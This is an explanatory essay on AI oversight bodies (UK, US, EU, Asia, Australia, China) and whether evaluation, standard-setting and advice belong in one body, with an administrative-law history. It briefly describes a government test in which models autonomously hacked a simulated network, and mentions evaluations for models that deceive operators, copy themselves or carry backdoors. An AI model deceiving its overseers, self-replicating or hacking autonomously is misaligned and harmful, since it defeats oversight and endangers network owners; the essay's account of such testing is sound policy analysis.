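# Should one AI oversight body test models, write the standards and advise government?

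## The three functions and how they depend on each other

Since late 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which are state-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI but usually have no power to regulate it. They focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Some also help write standards for how developers and others should test these models, and the institutes give their findings and recommendations to the ministers who make policy. An oversight body, in the widest sense, is any public body that performs at least one of these three functions for AI. A country can assign all three to one body or divide them among several. The choice matters because each function uses what the others produce, so a mistake or bias in one can pass into the next.

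### Evaluation, standards and advice

Evaluation means testing a model to measure what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The evaluator needs access to the model, preferably before release, along with computing power, a test environment and people able to build one. Some tests also require secret information. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper, argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. An evaluation produces a finding tied to its test conditions, such as how often a model succeeded with particular tools and a set amount of time. Developers can use the finding to decide on safeguards, and ministers can use it to understand the systems they are dealing with. The UK paper describes evaluations as systematic assessments that are not a "pass/fail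 test" and set no conditions for release, and it says the institute would not label any system "safe".

A standard is a written statement of what evaluators must test, how, and what result counts as acceptable. It may be voluntary or binding. Its writers start from evaluation results, since there is little point in requiring a test that nobody can run reliably. But those results don't settle what is acceptable, such as how often a model may succeed at breaking into a network, so somebody has to choose how much danger to accept, and on whose behalf. Developers then build to the standard, evaluators test against it, and regulators may write it into law. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) calls standards a more "prescriptive" function than research. It found that practice varies widely, from light-touch work on common procedures in Japan and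 the US to standards that feed into a wider regulatory process in the EU.

Advising means recommending to ministers, legislators or regulators what they should do. A test might produce the finding that a model broke into a network in every run. Before recommending that developers be required to vet customers for that model, an adviser also has to consider matters that no test covers, such as the burden on legitimate users and what the law allows. Few people receive the advice, and they are free to ignore it. The UK government separated findings from advice when it commissioned an international report on the science of advanced AI in 2023. The new institute would house the report's secretariat, and the report would inform policy without recommending any.

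Older fields of safety regulation distinguish between risk assessment, which is estimating how large a danger is, and risk management, which is deciding what to do about it. Evaluation falls under assessment and advice under management. Standard-setting involves both, because choosing a test method is assessment and setting a threshold is management. This is much of the reason it is hard to decide where standard-setting belongs.

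Testing in turn depends on standards and on the government that receives the advice. Evaluators want a standard so that they know which results matter, and ministers set the evaluators' budget and, if they legislate, decide their access to models.

None of the three functions involves giving a company permission or punishing it. Suppose a parliament barred the sale of any model that can break into a well-defended network, unless its safeguards meet a published standard. Checking each model against that standard would be conformity assessment. Licensing would be giving permission to sell, and enforcement would be the orders, fines or prosecutions that follow when a company sells without it. Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing or certifying organisation is competent and impartial. The state might also leave the testing to private or non-profit evaluators that it has licensed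 or designated, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The early institutes in the UK, the US and Japan had no regulatory powers, as Araujo and colleagues note, whereas the EU's AI Office regulates as well as evaluates. Where nothing legally depends on a report, a biased one does less damage, but a good one is easier to ignore.

### From test to decision: the UK test of December 2026

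The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into on its own. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and in which the builders planted no way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's public authority on cyber security, reviewed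 the design.

The AI Security Institute, a public body that describes itself as a research organisation within the UK's science and technology ministry, ran three OpenAI models on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release.

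The institute compared the result with a private scale, OpenAI's own policy for grading dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the top level, "Critical", for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The institute stated that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The news site Thesis9 connects the result to the second route in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

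OpenAI had already made the rating, which appears in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's public account of the model's tests and safeguards, dated 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the passage in which OpenAI says "We determined".

The institute's agreement is certainly worth something, because OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level down, at "High", and Zero Energy separated the models at the same point. The institute notes, though, that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. The agreement also required a good deal of judgement, since OpenAI's criterion contains no measure of "hardened". Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team responding to the attack. It was smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems or real users, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at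 the start than the institute intended, as Thesis9 recounts. Someone could fairly doubt that this was a hardened target in OpenAI's sense, but the institute regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

A public standard would have settled beforehand such points as whether defenders must be present, where the attacker starts and how many successes count, but none applied. These points depended instead on the institute's design choices and the company's wording. When the institute found that success on its own range supported the rating, it came close to defining "hardened", and so was doing a little standard-setting without having written a standard.

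The decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's. According to Thesis9, the company told the Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone wanting broader access. The important question for release was whether those measures were enough, and the institute's test could not answer it because the institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of attempts to talk it past its cyber restrictions, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote the threshold, applied it, chose the safeguards and vetting, and measured how well the safeguards worked.

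On the public side, advice came from a different body, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* addresses organisations that have networks to defend. It urges them to reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and patch flaws within hours, as the technology site KBY Technologies reports in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC did not run the test but had reviewed its design, so the adviser had some part in the evaluation. Ministers and Parliament would decide any rule about who may sell or use such a model. Under its founding terms, the institute is not a regulator and has no responsibility for release decisions, and nothing in those terms obliges anyone to act on its findings.

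### Why governments joined the functions

This kind of institute began in Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The US announced its own institute that month (renamed twice since and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI), and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues trace all three to the British process leading up to Bletchley. By October 2024 they counted seven jurisdictions with such an institute or something similar.

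The UK government argued in 2023 that it could not make good policy on a technology it did not understand, and that it had to build its own technical knowledge. The taskforce's research team became the core of the new UK institute, and companies and civil society groups offered to second staff to it. Expertise was scarce. The US institute had around a dozen people in 2024, and splitting them among three bodies would have left each with about four, hardly enough to run a serious evaluation, let alone keep up with the companies.

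There were also no settled methods to hand over to a separate standards body. Ministers wrote that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency, and that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies, where no outsider could verify them. In that situation, the people inventing the tests are also best able to write down how to run them. The UK paper therefore gave the institute the job of both developing and conducting evaluations, and described a role for government in promoting standardisation and good practice.

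The UK had no AI regulator to receive the institute's findings, so the testers were the obvious people to explain them to policymakers. The government had published a white paper on regulating AI but had not yet responded to the consultation on it. The institute also depended on companies' voluntary pledges to give it access to their models. Its lack of power to punish companies probably made that access easier to get, although the government did not say so.

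These are good reasons for pooling the work in 2023, but weaker reasons for pooling it permanently, because they all describe shortages that time and money could relieve. The founding paper makes a strong case for having public expertise but doesn't separately argue that one body should test, shape standards and advise. Even in Britain, the three jobs were never fully combined. The institute's stated functions were evaluation, research and information exchange, while the ministry kept other parts of the taskforce's mission as policy work, including strengthening the UK's AI capabilities. The institute, which did the testing, therefore sat inside a ministry with an interest in the industry's growth.

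### Which pairs conflict

Three ideas from law and the study of government describe what can go wrong. The first is regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to favour the interests of the industry it oversees over the public's. Capture need not involve bribery. An institute that relies on companies for models and seconded staff has obvious reasons to keep those companies content. Critics had already raised this worry by 2024. Araujo and colleagues, for example, describe the institutes' close relationship with industry as productive but possibly a threat to their impartiality.

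Self-review is judging one's own work, such as testing models against a standard one wrote. It is a risk even for honest evaluators, because people are slow to see faults in their own designs.

Separation of functions is the legal principle that people who investigate or prosecute a case should not also decide it. In this strict sense, it hardly applies to an institute that decides no cases. Lawyers and officials also use the phrase more broadly to mean separating any public tasks that conflict.

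The three functions form three pairs, and combining some pairs may cause more trouble than combining others. A body that evaluates models and writes standards may ignore a flaw that a test exposes in its own standard. A body that evaluates and advises may come to favour findings that support its recommendations, and ministers committed to a policy have a reason to pressure its evaluators. A body that advises and writes standards can urge ministers to make its own standards binding, or draft them to suit a policy the ministers already prefer. How much these problems matter depends on the consequences of a test result. At present, a result may affect a company's reputation and the tone of a government warning, but under a licensing law it could determine whether the company can sell the model at all.

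Dividing the functions between bodies also creates difficulties, and the December case illustrates some of them. A second public body wanting to check the work would have needed access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off, a range hard enough to be informative, and staff who could recognise a new kind of attack. To report before OpenAI published its system card, it would also have had to work quickly, because the card came out four days after the institute's testing ended on 13 November.

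## What today's institutes are mandated to do

The institutes that governments have founded since 2023 rest on different kinds of authority. South Korea's is based on a statute, while Britain's is based on a policy paper, which a later minister can replace without asking Parliament. Nearly all can test only what companies choose to hand over, whereas the European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

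### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute's founding document is a command paper, not an Act of Parliament. A command paper is a policy document that ministers present to Parliament and that needs no vote. The institute remains part of the science and technology ministry.

The UK government set four priorities for the institute's early evaluations: whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire weapons, how it might affect society through manipulation or bias, how well its safeguards held, and whether people could lose control of it. For the last of these, testers were to measure abilities such as deceiving the model's operators or copying itself.

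The paper's list of functions doesn't include advice, but the institute can advise through what the UK government called information exchange, which includes passing findings to policymakers and regulators and giving other parts of government technical help. The government added that the institute "will not determine government regulation". This limits the institute's influence, but probably not by much in daily practice, because the testers and the officials who draft AI policy work for the same Secretary of State.

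The mandate on standards is weaker still, because the paper gave the institute no duty to publish any. However, the paper lists methods for verifying that a system complies with the regulatory frameworks of the UK or other countries among the research projects the institute might take on. That research would supply tools for conformity assessment, though another body could do the checking.

The government also hoped the institute could act as a trusted intermediary between competing developers, because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what they can tell one another directly.

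Ministers promised in 2023 to keep funding the UK institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, which makes the UK budget roughly $80 million.

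In February 2025, the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and turned it further towards crime and national security. Ministers announced that it would not focus on bias, which the 2023 paper had listed among the harms to evaluate. They needed no vote to make this change, which showed how weak the institute's legal basis is. The same flexibility let the government build the institute within months, but it also lets the current minister set the institute's agenda.

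### CAISSI in the United States

The American body, which has had three names in three years, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute was to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, and to provide environments where researchers could test them. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

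The institute outlived the Biden administration, but its mission statement changed, as the government-technology site MeriTalk notes. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new list of duties that focused more on national security and foreign competition.

CAISI took its third name, CAISSI, in autumn 2026, after President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September. "Super Intelligence", or SI, is his preferred term for AI in general. Other agencies have been changing their wording too. NASA is updating its communications, according to its page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), which has been revised since the order. The duties listed on NIST's official page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence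 (CAISSI)*, are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

Most of CAISI's duties concern evaluation. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, which it examines for backdoors and covert influence.

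CAISI develops guidelines and best practices with the rest of NIST and helps industry develop voluntary standards. This wording reflects US practice, in which private bodies write most technical standards and NIST contributes measurements, drafts and staff. CAISI therefore helps write standards but is not their sole author, even within NIST.

The page lists no general duty for CAISI to advise on domestic policy. The closest instruction is to coordinate on evaluation methods and assessments with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office.

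CAISI's mandate also includes a duty that falls outside testing, writing standards and advising government. The centre must represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work with other NIST staff for US dominance of international standards. This duty could conflict with testing, because if the centre found that an American model was dangerous, its report might become the best argument for the foreign rules it is told to resist.

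The centre's priorities in March 2026 leaned the same way. In a slide presentation that month, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it:

- spreading the use of AI through the US economy
- shaping international conditions so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Security appears in the last two, but a general duty to find out whether American models are dangerous does not.

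In practice, the centre both tests models and writes guidance on testing. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and it has since assessed GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 24 November it released the draft guidance announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. The guidance covers how to test for "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example in planning a biological attack. Such tests fall within the centre's own remit.

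The centre's agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, may matter more to companies. NIST says that under this agreement the centre supports the evaluation of AI during procurement for USAi, a federal AI programme. CAISI cannot keep a model off the market, but a developer whose model does poorly could lose a government customer.

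The centre has only $10 million a year for all this. A new director lasted only days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. According to ABC News, members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and its officials now reportedly answer informally to a White House office. No statute requires the centre to publish anything or specifies who may direct its work.

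### The bill to put the centre into law

A bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would change that. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026. Its co-sponsors included the Democrat Valerie Foushee and Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee. The idea came from a bipartisan House task force on AI that Obernolte helped to lead in the previous Congress.

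The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The draft dated 16 June assigns it all three functions. Its director would make voluntary agreements with developers and run evaluations of American and foreign frontier systems, classified as well as unclassified. The centre would help NIST's laboratories develop standards, and it would publish those standards and assess whether developers were adopting them. The director would also have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. This last provision goes well beyond the current mandate because it would let the director reach the president's staff without going through the Commerce Department.

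The centre would have no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. Information it received from a company would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre could publish it only with the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate that company's related activity. This would separate testing from enforcement more completely than putting them in different agencies, because regulators elsewhere couldn't use the evidence either. Companies would have less reason to withhold information, but a serious finding might not lead to any action.

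Publishing the evaluations themselves would be optional. It isn't clear from the text whether a test result counts as company information, and a developer unhappy with a result would have an incentive to argue that it does.

Before publishing any standard, the director would have to consult AI developers. The clause names no other outside group, such as independent researchers or businesses that buy AI. The director would also decide which systems the law covers, by publishing a definition of a "covered frontier system" within 180 days. So the same office would set its own scope, test the systems within it and write the standards for those tests.

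The bill authorises $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The funding would cover six fiscal years, even though the law would expire five years after enactment. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president. The Commerce Secretary could study whether to move the centre out of NIST or make it a separate agency with more authority.

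The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June. It first adopted a substitute text that made "conforming and technical changes", according to the committee's summary. Members then added standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and tracking of AI that conducts AI research without human help. Foushee withdrew a proposal for child safety assessments.

The committee put off the question of funding. Obernolte said his own bill's $20 million was "insufficient" for so many duties and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. He conceded that nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and he dropped an attempt to lift the cap on technical experts for the same reason. Brian Babin said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that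 the amount should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed, but that he did not want the funding question to hinder the bill's later progress. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Even the withdrawn amendment would have given the American centre only slightly more funding than its British counterpart.

The bill then stalled over the summer, and in early August the tracking site Modern Action still listed the committee vote as its latest action. On 23 July Obernolte had introduced a much larger bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as a national framework for the most advanced models, with requirements that depend on the size of the developer. Like the earlier bill, it would write CAISI into law, and it would have CAISI certify the private auditors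 who check companies' compliance, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in late August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a September committee session on the act.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in February by the Republican Todd Young, would also codify the centre and have it develop voluntary testing standards. One of its co-sponsors, the Democrat Maria Cantwell, has since moved towards binding rules. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her October plan, which has no legislative text yet. NIST would set standards for frontier models, which government and outside groups would test continuously, and independent auditors would confirm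 compliance. A committee aide suggested that government should test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, and that outside testers might be suited to check whether agents deceive their operators.

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The unanimous committee vote shows that the centre itself is popular. Members agreed less readily on its size and, as the later proposals show, on whether it should remain a voluntary testing partner or become part of a regulatory system.

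### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office gets its main powers from a law, the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and which applies directly in all member states. The European Commission had created the office by a decision in January of that year, and it sits within the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy.

The EU AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations carries systemic risk.

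These duties are broad, and the details come from codes of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate such codes. The office organised the drafting of the first code, and independent experts wrote it with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. It appeared in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then judged it adequate.

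Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can point to the code to show that it is meeting the law, and a company that doesn't sign has to show this in some other way. Most of the leading Western developers signed, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Under the Act, European standards bodies are expected to produce formal standards that will serve the same purpose as the code. Until they do, the AI Office judges frontier models against a text whose drafting it managed.

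The duties took effect in August 2025, but the powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust that work to the AI Office. Under Article 89, the office monitors providers' compliance, including their adherence to codes of practice, and businesses that build on a model can complain to the office about the model's provider.

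Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents, including the results of a provider's own safety tests. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, whether or not it suspects a breach. The Commission can ask for access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation.

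Unlike every other institute's evaluations, the office's can lead to enforcement. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission is legally responsible for these decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice can review them, but the office that gathers the evidence is a department of the Commission.

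A scientific panel under Article 68 provides some independent expertise. The Commission selects its members, who must be independent of AI providers. They help develop evaluation methods, advise on which models carry systemic risk, and can send the office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which can lead to an evaluation. The panel can therefore formally raise issues the office has overlooked or would prefer to leave alone, but it can't compel the office to act.

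The office also advises, helping to prepare the Commission's guidelines and further AI legislation. Other units within it promote AI research and adoption in Europe. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to widen the office's role through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In addition to general-purpose models, the office would supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The proposal followed the same logic as Britain's 2023 decision to pool expertise, but the European office also has the power to punish.

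### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia

Japan placed its AI Safety Institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy and industry ministry, with several other ministries taking part. The institute works mainly on methods that others can use. Its best-known products are guides, including one on what an AI safety evaluation should cover and one on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

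South Korea's institute has a firmer legal basis. It opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, provides for such an institute and assigns it work on risk analysis, safety policy, evaluation methods and standardisation. Its statutory remit therefore includes testing, standards and advice to government, although mostly as research. The Ministry of Science and ICT holds the power to demand documents and fine companies.

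In 2024 Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre had started in 2022 with S$50 million of public money for research on trustworthy technology. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, produces the national frameworks for AI governance and launched AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems. The centre and the agency work closely together, but the centre's researchers do not make policy.

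Australia announced its institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding, and planned to start it in early 2026. It is part of the industry department, and its job is to test advanced AI, share its findings and advise the government on where existing law falls short. Regulators for fields such as consumer protection and privacy keep their own enforcement powers. The design is close to Britain's, and in both countries the host ministry has an interest in the industry's growth.

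### China's CAICT

China has no single counterpart to these institutes. In February 2025 a group of Chinese research organisations formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in international discussions of AI safety. One participant, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is a much older research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its work extends far beyond AI, and its laboratories have long tested telephones and network equipment.

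CAICT openly and routinely performs all three functions. It tests AI models and has published safety benchmarks for them since 2024. It also provides the secretariat for the technical committee on AI standards that the ministry set up in December 2024. As the ministry's think tank, it produces research and policy proposals. It has also gathered safety commitments from leading Chinese developers through an industry alliance it helps run.

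The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has the power to stop a product; CAICT does not. Companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must go through a security assessment and register with the regulator. CAICT is therefore a fairly clear example of one body that tests models, drafts standards and advises for a ministry without issuing the permits. That ministry is also responsible for building up the Chinese technology industry, so it has a stake in both CAICT's advice and its test results.

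### Common and rare combinations

| Body | Evaluation | Standards | Advice | Legal basis | Host | Budget | Can it compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Promotes good practice | Informs ministers | Policy paper | Science and technology ministry | About $80 million a year | No |
| CAISSI (US) | Yes | Drafts guidance, helps industry write voluntary standards | Assessments shared with other agencies | No statute of its own | NIST, Commerce Department | $10 million a year | No |
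| EU AI Office | Yes | Organises codes of practice | Helps prepare guidelines and laws | AI Act and a Commission decision | European Commission | Within the Commission's budget | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Mainly methods | Publishes guides | Supports several ministries | Government decision | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Within its host's budget | No |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | Yes | Research on standardisation | Policy research | AI Basic Act | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Within its host's budget | No, but the ministry can demand documents |
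| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Yes | Contributes research | Limited | Government designation | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million at founding in 2022 | No |
| Australia AI Safety Institute | Yes | Minor role | Advises on gaps in the law | Government decision | Industry department | A$29.9 million at launch | No |
| CAICT (China) | Yes | Runs a standards committee's secretariat | Advises its ministry | State research institute | Industry and information technology ministry | Part of its wider budget | Not on its own authority |

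The most common kind of institute mainly evaluates models, but also informs ministers and has some role in standards. It relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Britain's and Australia's institutes are the clearest examples. Japan's institute and CAISSI put more of their effort into guidance, but neither can require developers to follow it. In these countries, "standard-setting" usually means publishing a recommended method without saying how much risk is acceptable.

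Fewer bodies have all three functions as settled parts of their job. CAICT and the AI Office do. South Korea's institute has them in its statute, and the American centre would join this group under H.R. 9363. Bodies that only evaluate are rarer still, and Singapore's university centre is the nearest example.

The AI Office is the only institute that can test a model against its developer's wishes, and the only one whose parent institution can act on its findings by fining the developer or withdrawing the model.

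## What administrative law says about separating functions

Lawyers have long worried about arrangements like the EU's, in which one institution investigates a company and then decides whether to fine it. The rules they developed protect people and companies whose cases officials are deciding, so they rarely bind AI institutes. But they show which combinations of functions judges and legislators have found dangerous, and some would apply if a government let test results determine whether a company may sell its model.

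### Separate agencies or separate staff

The oldest of these rules is that no one may judge their own case. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke applied it to London's College of Physicians, which had fined and jailed a doctor, Thomas Bonham, for practising without its licence. The college kept half of such fines. Coke said its officers could not be judges, enforcers and parties at once.

Three centuries later Americans had much the same argument about federal agencies. Congress had created bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Many of them could make rules, charge companies with breaking the law and then judge the charges. In 1937 a committee on government management led by Louis Brownlow told President Franklin Roosevelt that the independent commissions had become a headless "fourth branch" of government. The committee wanted to move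 them into ordinary departments and leave only the judging to an independent section. Critics in the legal profession wanted the courts to supervise agencies more closely, and in 1940 Congress passed a bill to do this. Roosevelt vetoed it, partly because a committee his Attorney General had set up was about to report on the same question.

The Attorney General's Committee on Administrative Procedure, chaired by the lawyer Dean Acheson, reported in January 1941 after studying the agencies one by one. It agreed that mixing functions did harm. An investigator who helps decide a case may bring in facts that nobody tested at the hearing, and someone who has spent months arguing one side can't easily judge it fairly. But the committee thought the problem lay in the individuals, whose disqualifications it called "personal psychological ones". Its remedy was therefore to keep the people who investigate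 and argue cases away from the people who decide them. It proposed independent hearing commissioners within each agency, who would hear the evidence and make the first decision. When the agency's heads reviewed that decision, the investigators would be able to give their views only in the open, where the accused company could answer them.

The majority therefore saw little need to split agencies in two. It thought a full split would create more agencies, divide responsibility for a single policy between bodies that might pursue conflicting aims, and hinder informal settlements, which resolved most cases. Three members wanted Congress to go further. Congress has sometimes done so, as in 1970, when it divided rule-making, research and appeals on workplace safety among three bodies.

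The committee's diagnosis fits AI testing well. An engineer who helped build a cyber range is badly placed to judge whether it was a fair test, whichever agency they work for. The remedy is harder to apply because it requires an agency with enough staff to give the two jobs to different people. The American institute was so small in 2024 that it would have struggled to find an expert on cyber evaluations who had not worked on the one under review.

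### Section 554(d), step by step

Congress wrote much of the committee's approach into the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make rules and decide cases. Its rule on separating functions, 5 U.S.C. § 554(d), covers only cases that another statute requires an agency to decide "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". In these cases, known as formal adjudication, the parties present evidence and the agency must base its decision on that evidence. Agencies settle far more matters informally, and section 554(d) does not apply to them.

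In a formal case, the section restricts the employee who presides over the hearing, usually an administrative law judge. The judge may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and a chance to take part, and may not work under the supervision of anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency.

The section also bars anyone who has investigated or prosecuted a case from helping to decide that case or a factually related one, or from advising those who do. They may take part only as a witness or as counsel, in public proceedings. One agency can therefore investigate, prosecute and judge the same company, provided that it uses different employees.

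Congress made three exceptions:

- **Initial licences.** The restrictions do not apply when an agency decides whether to grant a licence for the first time.
- **Rates.** They do not apply to disputes about the rates, facilities or practices of public utilities and carriers.
- **Agency heads.** They do not apply to the agency itself or to members of the body that runs it.

In decisions on initial licences and rates, nobody is accused of anything, and the answer depends mainly on technical and policy questions about the future, so the decision-maker may need help from the staff who studied the application. The exception for agency heads exists because somebody has to be responsible for the agency's work as a whole. Under it, commissioners may vote to open an investigation, approve the charges and later decide the case.

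Another exception could matter more for AI. Section 554(a)'s requirements do not apply where decisions "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections". An inspector can check whether a sample of grain meets its grade by examining it, and a hearing would add little. If a law made a model's release depend on a fixed score in a fixed test, the exception might well apply, which would let the people who ran the test also make the decision. Much would depend on how "solely" was read. In the UK institute's December test, for instance, someone still had to judge whether a network with no active defenders counted as "hardened". A developer could fairly argue that a decision based on that judgement did not rest solely on a test.

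### How much bias a challenger must show

The Supreme Court read the separation rule broadly in *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950). Immigration officials had arrested Wong, a Chinese seaman, for overstaying his shore leave. An immigrant inspector heard the case and recommended deportation. This inspector had not investigated Wong, but inspectors took turns investigating and hearing cases, so two colleagues might judge each other's investigations. No one else appeared for the government, and the immigration service's rules required the presiding inspector to question Wong on the government's behalf and present the evidence against him.

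The government admitted that the hearing didn't comply with the APA but argued that the Act did not apply, because the immigration statute had not expressly called for a hearing. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court, replied that the Constitution required one, and that Congress could hardly have meant to give less protection in hearings required by the Constitution than in those required only by statute. He relied heavily on the 1941 report and concluded that the inspectors' practice mixed functions in the way Congress had wanted to curb. Wong won, but within months Congress exempted deportation hearings from the Act, and in 1955 the Court accepted a later version of the exemption. Because the APA's separation rule is an ordinary statute, Congress can exempt any agency from it, including one for AI.

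The Constitution requires much less, as the Court held in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical examining board investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor licensed in the state who performed abortions in Milwaukee. It held a closed hearing, which his lawyer could attend but without cross-examining witnesses. The board then called a second hearing, at which the same members would decide whether to suspend his licence on charges that included practising under another name. A federal district court stopped the second hearing, ruling that the board could not be impartial about its own investigation.

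The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that combining investigation and judgement does not in itself deny anyone due process, the fair procedure that the Constitution guarantees. Courts presume that officials are honest, so a challenger must show that, on a realistic view of human psychology, the combination creates so great a risk of actual bias or prejudgement that courts must forbid it. The justices compared the board to a judge who finds good reason to suspect someone, issues an arrest warrant and then presides over the trial.

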